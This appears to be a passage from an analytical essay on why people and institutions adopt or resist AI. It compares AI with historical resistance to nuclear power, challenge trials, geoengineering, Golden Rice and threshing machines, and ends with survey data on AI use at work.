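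Doctors make a related mistake when they combine an AI's assessment with their own. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists failed to get the full benefit of an AI that reads X-rays. They were too confident in their own readings and treated the AI's as independent, even though both came largely from the same image. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

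If a hospital paid for an accurate AI system but saw almost no improvement because of how its doctors weighed the advice, it would be reasonable for the manager to cancel the subscription. Patients would still lose the benefit the system could have given them.

Employees may also avoid AI, or hide their use of it, because of what colleagues will think. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll tested this in four experiments with about 4,400 people, published in 2025. Participants judged workers who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources. In a hiring exercise, managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose candidates who did, while managers who often used it preferred such candidates.

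A worker whose boss distrusts AI has a good reason to be careful about using it. This resistance should weaken as AI spreads, because more bosses will use it themselves. It could still delay the start of adoption considerably, as in the Bass model when everyone waits for someone else to go first.

### Stuck at partial adoption

Adoption can also stall even though nobody is making a mistake. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors whose hospital introduces an AI system that could change how a whole clinic works. Its example is software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can reject it, use it only to save typing, or reorganise her appointments around it so that the clinic can see more patients. Reorganising benefits her only if enough colleagues do the same, because until then the booking system and the administrative staff still follow the old timetable.

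Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor who uses the software only for notes gains three hours a week. If she also reorganises her appointments, the disruption takes five hours and the change saves two, so she loses three hours if she does it alone. If most of the clinic reorganises, everyone who takes part gains a further ten hours and ends up seven ahead. The doctors would all be better off reorganising together, but the first to do it would go from gaining three hours to losing three. Once everyone uses the software only for notes, no doctor has a reason to change alone.

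In Ercole's model, doctors copy colleagues who seem to be doing well rather than calculating any of this. They drift into the trap unless a large enough group starts out beyond the tipping point, but doctors who calculated perfectly could get stuck there too. Distrust makes this worse, because the more time the new system frees, the more tempted the hospital is to break its promise to share that time and fill it with extra patients instead. Doctors who expect this will not bother to reorganise. Colleagues may also resent someone who breaks with the usual routine.

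Ercole suggests introducing such systems to whole teams at once and fixing the doctors' share of the gains by contract. He has not fitted the model to data, so we can't tell from it how common the trap is. The model may also be too optimistic in assuming that doctors who don't reorganise get none of the wider gains. If they got those ten hours anyway, through a better-run clinic, nobody in the example would ever have a reason to reorganise.

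The model also helps explain how Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can cite surveys showing that most doctors use AI, even though hospitals have barely changed, because every doctor in the trap uses AI. The systems that could help most are also the most likely to get stuck, because they require the most people to change together.

### When waiting is worth more than adopting

A technology can be worth adopting on average and still be worth delaying. Suppose an AI system would save a hospital $1 million a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would make it cost the hospital $3 million a year instead. Suppose also that the hospital cannot remove the system once the staff have reorganised around it.

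If a hospital installs a new system now, it has a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $30 million, for an expected value of $6 million. Waiting is worth more if other hospitals' experience will reveal any fault within a year, because the hospital can then install the system only if it is sound. Giving up a year of savings reduces the possible gain to $9 million, but a 90% chance of that gain with no risk of the loss has an expected value of $8.1 million.

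| | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital can never remove the system | $6.0 million | $8.1 million |
| Hospital can remove it after a year | $8.7 million | $8.1 million |
| Hospital can never remove it, and the year reveals nothing | $6.0 million | $5.4 million |

Waiting to adopt a better technology makes sense only if mistakes are hard to undo and the delay brings information. If every hospital waits a year for the others to go first, they learn nothing and all lose a year of the technology's benefits.

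Larger gains change the answer only if the possible harm does not grow with them. If the system saved $4 million a year and a fault still cost $3 million a year, installing it now would be worth $33 million and waiting would be worth $32.4 million. But if a fault in this more powerful system cost $12 million a year, installing it now would be worth $24 million, so the hospital should wait.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, some of the sectors that use it will be unable to switch back. Society initially suspects that it may be harmful, but becomes more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt the new technology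 first in the sectors where it could do the least harm, then in others as evidence of its safety accumulates.

In their main example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot go back to the old one, and the damage each year is between one and five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8% instead, it should take almost 60.

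Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, as in the hospital example with the $12 million fault. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

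They also find that private firms adopt too quickly if part of the damage falls on other people. A social network might profit from AI that floods it with false stories, while everyone else bears the harm. Resistance that seems excessive to the company may then be about right for society.

These results support caution in general much better than they support a delay of 40 or 60 years. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the first years. If the new technology were ten times as productive from the start and grew by 2.6% a year, about 61% of sectors would adopt it at once under the same formula. The formula works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the rate at which society discounts the future, here 4% a year, so it can't be applied to an economy growing by 30%. The example also assumes that society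 learns about the danger just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, some early adoption is valuable for the information alone, a case Acemoglu and Lensman leave to later research.

### How to recognise an error

Refusing AI is an error if the people refusing would gain from using it, by their own standards, and have enough evidence to know it. The best way to test whether a refusal is an error is usually to change one thing and see whether they still refuse.

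Suppose the lawyers at a firm ignore a tool that reviews contracts. The firm could show some of them how accurate the tool has been on their own past contracts. If they start using it and are still using it a year later, they had probably misjudged it. But if they bill by the hour, a tool that halves the time also halves the fee, and they might start using it only when the firm moves to fixed prices. If lawyers refuse to switch individually but agree when their whole department switches together, they were stuck in something like Ercole's trap. Lawyers who try the tool properly and then give it up deserve some benefit of the doubt, as the Kenyan farmers did.

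Nobody can run such experiments on a national law, but it is possible to check whether a refusal comes from caution, because caution should weaken as good evidence of safety accumulates. A regulator who keeps an AI system out of hospitals for safety reasons should be able to say in advance which results would justify allowing it. If those results arrive and the ban stays, either safety was not the real reason or the regulator has made a mistake. A city that bans self-driving cars despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers may be protecting taxi drivers' jobs. That would be a political choice about who should bear the losses from change, so better safety figures would not alter it.

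Even plain errors can last a long time if nobody has a reason to correct them. The practices that the consultants brought to the Indian textile plants had been standard elsewhere for decades. AI companies have much to gain by correcting people who underestimate their products, so refusals based on that error should fade sooner, but the companies have much less reason to correct people who expect too much.

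## When opposition has stopped a technology and when it has faded

Opponents of a technology don't need to persuade every user to refuse it if they can win a ban, block a building site or stop an experiment. Two historical cases used to predict how resistance will affect AI are more complicated than their reputations suggest. People who expect resistance to delay AI by decades often point to nuclear plants, which American utilities almost stopped building for a generation, while those who expect it to fail point to the English workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution.

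### How American reactors became expensive

Most technologies get cheaper as builders gain experience. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculated learning rates for reactors in seven countries. In the United States the rate was 23% until the late 1960s. It then dropped to minus 94%, meaning the cost nearly doubled with each doubling of the world's capacity. Costs began to rise later in Canada and Europe, and later still in Asia.

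*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that American nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s, similar reactors routinely took 150 to 200 months, and the most expensive eventually cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

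In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the country. Klee's forecast of a backlash against AI relies on this example. Plants under construction at the time and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The nuclear industry's problems began before the Three Mile Island accident, which made them worse. Costs had already been rising for about ten years. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Protests began even earlier. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI,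 Heninger describes how local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s.

After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge nuclear programme without consulting the public or parliament, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Its utility built reactors in series of the same design, usually taking 65 to 90 months for each, and costs rose only modestly within each series. Koomey and colleagues object that the official French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and other costs and €23 billion of interest. Including these raises the total bill by 45%, a large correction but much smaller than the roughly tenfold rise in American costs.

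### How much of the rise came from regulation

Between 1971 and 1978, the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 to 143. Regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court ruling on the environmental effects of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, forced changes that affected 88 reactors.

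The delays were expensive because a utility pays interest on a plant before it can sell any electricity. At 8% a year, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 80% to one that takes 14. The utility also might never be allowed to switch the plant on. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) describes company directors asking what would happen if they spent $2 billion to $3 billion over 12 to 14 years and the plant could not operate. This happened on Long Island, New York, where a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never opened commercially because local and state officials refused to approve evacuation plans.

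The closest accounting of rising American costs supports a more mixed explanation than that of Heninger, who blames regulation for most of the increase. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. They also studied the airtight containment building around the reactor in detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 30% of that increase came directly from safety compliance, for example when inspections interrupted the work. A new design that needed much thicker steel also raised costs, as did poor management. In one survey of building sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

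The 30% figure probably understates the effect of regulation. Engineers redesigned the building partly to make it safer, and changing rules disrupted schedules in ways that are hard to trace. But some American builders coped much better than others under the same regulator. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that a Florida utility finished a reactor after the Three Mile Island accident, having built it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt.

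The low reactor prices of the 1960s may also have been misleading. Koomey and colleagues argue that the costs of small demonstration reactors are a poor guide to the costs of large ones. Westinghouse and General Electric then sold larger reactors at guaranteed prices to attract customers. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, reports that the manufacturers lost money on these deals, and that utilities and their customers bore the risk afterwards. It blames activist regulators for later cost overruns, but also criticizes government subsidies for encouraging companies to build ever larger reactors to many different designs.

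This affects estimates of how much harm opposition caused. Lang calculates that if early learning rates had continued, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths from air pollution. That would have required the cost of an American reactor to fall to $349 per kilowatt. A gas-fired plant costs at least $700 per kilowatt, according to figures Heninger collects, and a nuclear plant needs turbines and generators as well as a reactor. Lang also does not examine why costs began to rise after falling, so his estimate can't be treated as a measure of the harm caused by regulation.

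Americans could stop building reactors because they had other ways to generate electricity. According to a policy paper from the French institute Ifri, American utilities had vast reserves of coal and gas, unlike those in France and Japan. Heninger estimates that if cheap reactors supplied 20% of American electricity in place of coal, the country would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and up to 20,000 lives. If the reactors replaced gas instead, it would save almost no money and about 2,000 lives.

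### Why the rules were hard to loosen

As Barnett's side noted, officials are blamed for what they permit but not for what they forbid. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary by Rick Korzekwa, gives this as a main reason officials can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars. The same imbalance explains the regulatory ratchet, in which an accident gives officials a reason to add a rule but a safe year seldom gives them a reason to remove one.

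Radiation rules may make nuclear safety requirements even stricter over time. American reactor operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking cost into account. Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney complain that this standard has no stopping point, because whenever reactors become cheaper, operators can afford another safety measure.

The industry also lost its expertise in building reactors. In 2007 the American regulator received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011) counts 24 reactors proposed within the following year, when gas was at record prices. Gas then became cheap, and utilities finished only two of the 24, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost about $35 billion, partly because hardly anyone had recent experience of building one. Meanwhile, as *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*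 argues, solar panels and batteries improved enormously. Opponents had claimed that nuclear power was uneconomic, and by stopping construction they helped to make it so.

In other countries, opponents of nuclear power won outright bans. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its reactors by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided the same year to close its remaining plants. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in higher running costs and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefits from reduced nuclear waste and accident risk were about $0.2 billion a year.

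But opposition has recently weakened. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that Swiss lawmakers backed new plants in June. In September the Italian Senate approved a legal framework for nuclear power by 81 votes to 51, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). About 55% of Italians now support a new generation of plants, and support is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. In the United States, companies are trying to revive three closed plants, largely to supply data centres. One is the Three Mile Island reactor next to the damaged one, which ran until 2019. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the owner hopes to restart the reactor before the end of 2027.

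Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that governments are undermining nuclear safety to supply AI with power. If so, restrictions on nuclear power can be loosened when demand is strong enough. Italy took 39 years to do this, though, and its new law does not authorise any reactors. Industry estimates put a small 300-megawatt reactor at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, so investors may stay away even if voters no longer object.

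### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some of the volunteers and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers deliberately, so they can find out within weeks whether a vaccine works, using only a few dozen people. Researchers did not run a challenge trial for covid until 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

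AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this caution cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that licensing would come one to eight months sooner, saving 720,000 years of life for each month gained. If a typical covid death shortened a life by ten years, that would mean 72,000 to 576,000 deaths prevented.

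The upper estimates are hard to believe. Britain authorised its first covid vaccine at the beginning of December 2020. Eight months earlier, companies had barely begun to test whether their vaccines were safe. Researchers also need time to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infects people without making them very ill. A British team announced its plans in October 2020 and infected its first volunteers in March 2021. Moderna's large ordinary trial produced its main result in under four months because so many people were already catching the disease. Preparing from the beginning of the pandemic might have gained a month or two, which would still have saved many lives.

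The main obstacle was the ethics committees that must approve medical research. In the United States, a 1974 law gave them their present role after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors had left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Blame is uneven here too, because families of people who die waiting for a vaccine will probably never hear of the trial a committee refused. The drug companies had little reason to fight the committees. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier, so most of the trillions would have gone to the public.

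According to the trade publication PharmaVoice, researchers still start about 30 challenge trials a year, around 2% of all studies of infectious diseases, and one such trial helped a cholera vaccine win American approval in 2016.

### Research on cooling the planet

No government has tried spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft, which could cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In a study for AI Impacts, Heninger estimates that this form of geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year by the middle of the century.

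Before 2006 most scientists avoided writing about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and journals published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. The taboo on outdoor experiments lasted longer. British researchers planned to spray water from a balloon but gave up in 2012. A Harvard team wanted to release a little mineral dust, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Scandinavia and Russia, objected to a preliminary flight over Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything.

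Opponents have serious reasons. Spraying might shift rainfall, and if it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years. Governments might also use it as an excuse to keep burning coal. The European Union has taken a precautionary position, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025). Heninger thinks the risks of spraying are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but he says governments hold back because nobody has done the experiments that would measure them. Protesters who stop an experiment by citing the lack of evidence therefore prevent that evidence from being collected.

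The enormous benefit overstates the temptation, because it would be spread over the whole world. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year by acting alone. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls, and an oil company would risk a boycott for a small and doubtful profit. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts' cases show strong resistance to temptation. People may have turned down $10 billion rather than a trillion, which would be much less impressive.

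### Golden Rice

In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters tore up a test field in the Philippines. The Philippine government allowed farmers to grow it in 2021. In April 2024 a court withdrew the permit after a petition by Greenpeace and local farmers' groups.

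The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay to Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. Some of the delay had causes other than opposition. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover point out that breeders struggled for years to match the yields of ordinary varieties. The court's decision came after breeders had solved those problems, so it is a much clearer victory for the opposition than the previous 20 years of delay.

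The inventors had arranged for poor farmers to use the rice without paying a licence fee, so no company could make much money by defending it. Farmers also had little to gain, since customers pay no more for yellow rice. Governments could give children vitamin capsules instead.

### The English machine-breakers

The English farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had no such protection. In winter, many of them lived by threshing, beating grain loose from its stalks by hand. Farmers had begun to buy machines that did the work with fewer people. Starting in Kent, labourers smashed the machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

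In 2020 the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots, since the labourers also had grievances about bad harvests and harsh poor relief. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify which parishes had the machines. Riots were about twice as common in those parishes. Those parishes might have been prone to riot for some other reason, so the economists also compared parishes by soil, because the machines were most useful for wheat. Parishes whose soil suited wheat had more machines and more riots.

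Neither the Luddites nor the Swing rioters stopped mechanisation. Between 1811 and 1816, the British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, textile workers who broke knitting frames and other machinery, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. After the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines, the government hanged 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia.

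The farm labourers' rebellion was crushed, but it may have delayed threshing machines by ten or twenty years because the machines were only slightly profitable. Labour was so cheap in southern England that many farmers gained little from them and could easily do without them. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale after the riots, and they considered the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Steam-powered threshing became common only around the middle of the century.

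### How alarm becomes law

The labourers knew what they stood to lose, but sometimes a whole country becomes alarmed about something that threatens few people directly. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described such moral panics in a 1972 book about the mods and rockers, two groups of young people who fought at English seaside resorts in 1964. Newspapers wrote of a "day of terror" in Clacton, where the damage came to about £500. In Cohen's account, reporters simplify and exaggerate a threat, public figures denounce it, and experts propose explanations and cures. The coverage can also make the problem worse, as it did when it drew more young people to the beaches. The alarm then fades, though laws passed in response sometimes remain. Parliament raised the penalties for malicious damage in 1964.

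The psychologist Amy Orben argued in 2020 that alarm about new media follows a cycle. A technology such as radio becomes popular with children, and adults worry that it is harming them. Politicians hand the question to scientists, who start almost from scratch instead of building on studies of the previous technology. By the time they have good evidence, nearly everyone uses the technology and a new one is causing alarm. A 1941 study in a medical journal claimed that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media. Orben argues that the research came too late to guide anyone, but she does not say the technologies were harmless.

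Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained in 1999 how alarm can produce lasting rules. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid story makes the danger seem more common. Someone who hears neighbours worrying takes their worry as evidence and passes it on. Others who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each person who speaks up or stays silent makes the belief look better supported, until politicians find it risky to disagree. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they note that activists and companies can set one off on purpose.

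Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. In 1978 residents began to blame the waste for miscarriages and illness, and national news coverage made toxic dumps seem an urgent danger everywhere. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which is still in force, to clean them up. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm at Love Canal was weak, and that the country was spending far too much on old dumps compared with worse dangers.

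Alarm about media has usually done little to change their use. American senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993, and the industry responded with age ratings and kept growing. Comic books suffered more after similar hearings in 1954. Publishers adopted a code that banned gruesome pictures and required good to triumph over evil. Parents could not stop millions of children from reading comics, but most wholesalers refused to carry any without the code's seal of approval, and many horror and crime titles disappeared. The last publishers dropped the code only in 2011. The effects of alarm seem to last longer when it creates an organisation whose approval is required.

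Even then, rules can loosen. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because residents feared that Harvard might release a new disease. The city let the work resume under safeguards the next year. No accident happened, and within a few years federal officials had exempted most such experiments from their strictest rules. Scientists had themselves asked for caution in 1974, so they had the credibility to say when they thought it was no longer necessary.

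### Whether fear of AI is a "technopanic"

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, place AI in this tradition. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics argue calmly. But they object that news outlets compete to publish the most frightening claims, especially about human extinction, and that frightened politicians may then pass rules that stifle useful products. The signs of panic they list include religious language about the end of the world, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the downsides of those controls.

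The last sign is a fair test because anyone who proposes to halt a technology ought to say what people would lose. The other signs concern how a warning sounds, and a correct warning can sound dramatic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers dismissed the idea as speculation. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase down the gases. Industry had substitutes within a few years, and the gases have almost disappeared from new products.

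Using the word "technopanic" also prejudges the argument, because in ordinary English a panic is an overreaction. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define the term more broadly, as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, but that would also cover the response to the ozone hole. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made a similar objection to Cohen's followers in 1986, arguing that one has to measure a danger before calling the reaction to it disproportionate. That was possible in Clacton, where someone could count the broken windows. Nobody can yet measure the danger of a future AI escaping human control, and the disagreement is mainly about how likely that is.

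Weiss-Blatt and colleagues could answer that fear unsupported by measurement is a poor basis for law. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about who should bear the burden of proof, and calling the other side panicked does not help settle it. Many of the people they quote work on AI, unlike the editors and bishops in Cohen's account. Their expertise makes the warnings harder to dismiss as ignorance, though knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

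### What the cases have in common

Several conditions might help opponents succeed. They need a specific target, such as a building site or a small number of suppliers. They also benefit if officials take the blame for approving a technology but not for refusing it, if some people stand to lose a great deal, and if the public remembers an accident or scandal. Good substitutes make a technology easier to refuse. But adopters who can keep the gains have a reason to fight back.

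| | US nuclear power | Challenge trials | Geo-engineering | Golden Rice | Threshing machines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sites | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Blame only for approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In some fields |
| Concentrated losers | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memorable accident or scandal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not yet |
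| Good substitutes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | For now |
| Gains the adopter can keep | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Building AI and using it differ in how easy they are to oppose. Protesters can easily find data centres, and some already oppose them. But Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, and people can use chatbots in private. Only a few companies make the most advanced models and chips, although anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it. A medical regulator will be blamed for approving a bad AI system, whereas a software manager is more likely to be blamed for falling behind.

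Many workers could lose their jobs to AI, and unlike the farm labourers of 1830, they can vote. No accident has yet become a symbol of AI as Three Mile Island did of nuclear power. Human professionals are still a good substitute for AI in most work, but they will be a worse one if AI becomes much cheaper and more capable. Companies can also keep much of what they gain from AI. Korzekwa expects its value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. In this respect, AI is more like the threshing machine than any of the technologies that opponents stopped.

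The table can't show which features matter most, because it has seven features and only five past cases. For example, the labourers who opposed threshing machines might have lost because the machines had many suppliers, because there was no regulator, because farmers could keep the gains, or because the government was willing to hang people.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to collect technologies that people had resisted and so could not show how often resistance fails. Suppose that 100 technologies needed large, visible sites and opponents stopped five of them. A researcher who studied only those five would find a visible site every time and miss the other 95, where opponents failed. Airports, dams and oil refineries also have visible sites and frightened neighbours, and companies have built thousands of them.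 There may also be a bias in the other direction, because nobody counts technologies that opponents stopped before anyone knew their value.

All the successful opponents were also resisting gains that were fairly small or that no single country could have kept much of. Heninger's $16 billion a year from cheaper nuclear power is less than a tenth of 1% of American output. Adding $30 billion for avoided climate damage and 20,000 lives saved, at $10 million each (roughly the value American regulators use), brings the total to just under 1%. The trillions from geoengineering would be at most about a tenth of today's world output, and any one country could have kept only a small share. These cases therefore don't show whether voters would turn down a tenfold rise in income, but opponents have held out for decades against gains at least as large as those that most individual AI rules would block.

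## How AI is being used and resisted

AI has spread quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but most users rely on it for only a small part of their work. Americans have grown more worried about it, and voters, school districts, unions and state legislatures have begun to restrict it.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Surveys of AI use give very different results because they measure different things. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February about chatbots. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. Economists led by Alexander Bick ask workers every quarter how much of their working time involves generative AI, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises the answers.

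| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 49% | February 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Spring 2026 |
| Workers who use AI in their job every day | 12% | Late 2025 |
| Working hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Spring 2026 |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | Spring 2026 |

These figures have been rising. Two years earlier, 33% of adults used chatbots, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The share of working hours was 4.1% in the summer of 2024, a little above the range that Bick's group first published for that period.

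Workers reported saving about 23 minutes for each hour of AI-assisted work in 2024 and about 21 minutes in 2026, even though AI models improved greatly in between. Total savings rose only because people used AI for more of their work. Savings per hour may not have grown because the people who started later had less suitable jobs, or because workers moved on to harder tasks.

AI would have raised output per hour by roughly 2% if workers spent all the saved time producing more, and the gain would have grown by about a third of a percentage point each year since 2024. The true gain could be smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. The workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had had no detectable effect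 on their pay or hours.

People are also poor judges of how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks newer tools probably do speed programmers up, but it had trouble measuring by how much because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

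### What firms report

Official figures for businesses are lower than those for workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. But most firms are small, and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year employed 32% of workers.

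*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. Firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but the gap suggests that many people use AI in businesses that do not report using it.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that about 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from about 9% in 2023. The European Union average was also 20%, but the share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the difference between countries to their mix of workers and firms. How firms manage their staff also matters, as does whether they encourage them to use AI.

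Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and its respondents come disproportionately from large companies, so the figure for all firms is probably lower. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

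This is close to what we would expect from the history of factory electrification. But one industry, software, has moved much faster. Software companies have changed how programmers work within about two years, as Anthropic's figures on its own code illustrate.

### Where workers leave AI unused

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for, and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%.

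Bick and colleagues then compared actual use with the rate expected from an earlier assessment of which tasks AI could help with. AI use was 5% for prescribing medical treatments, against an expected 26%, and 8% for checking documents for accuracy or compliance, against 28%. Among receptionists, it was 8%, against 54%. The researchers suggest that privacy rules, liability and rigid procedures hold such workers back. But half of the people who research laws and precedents used AI for it, about twice the expected rate, so regulating a profession does not necessarily keep AI out of its work.

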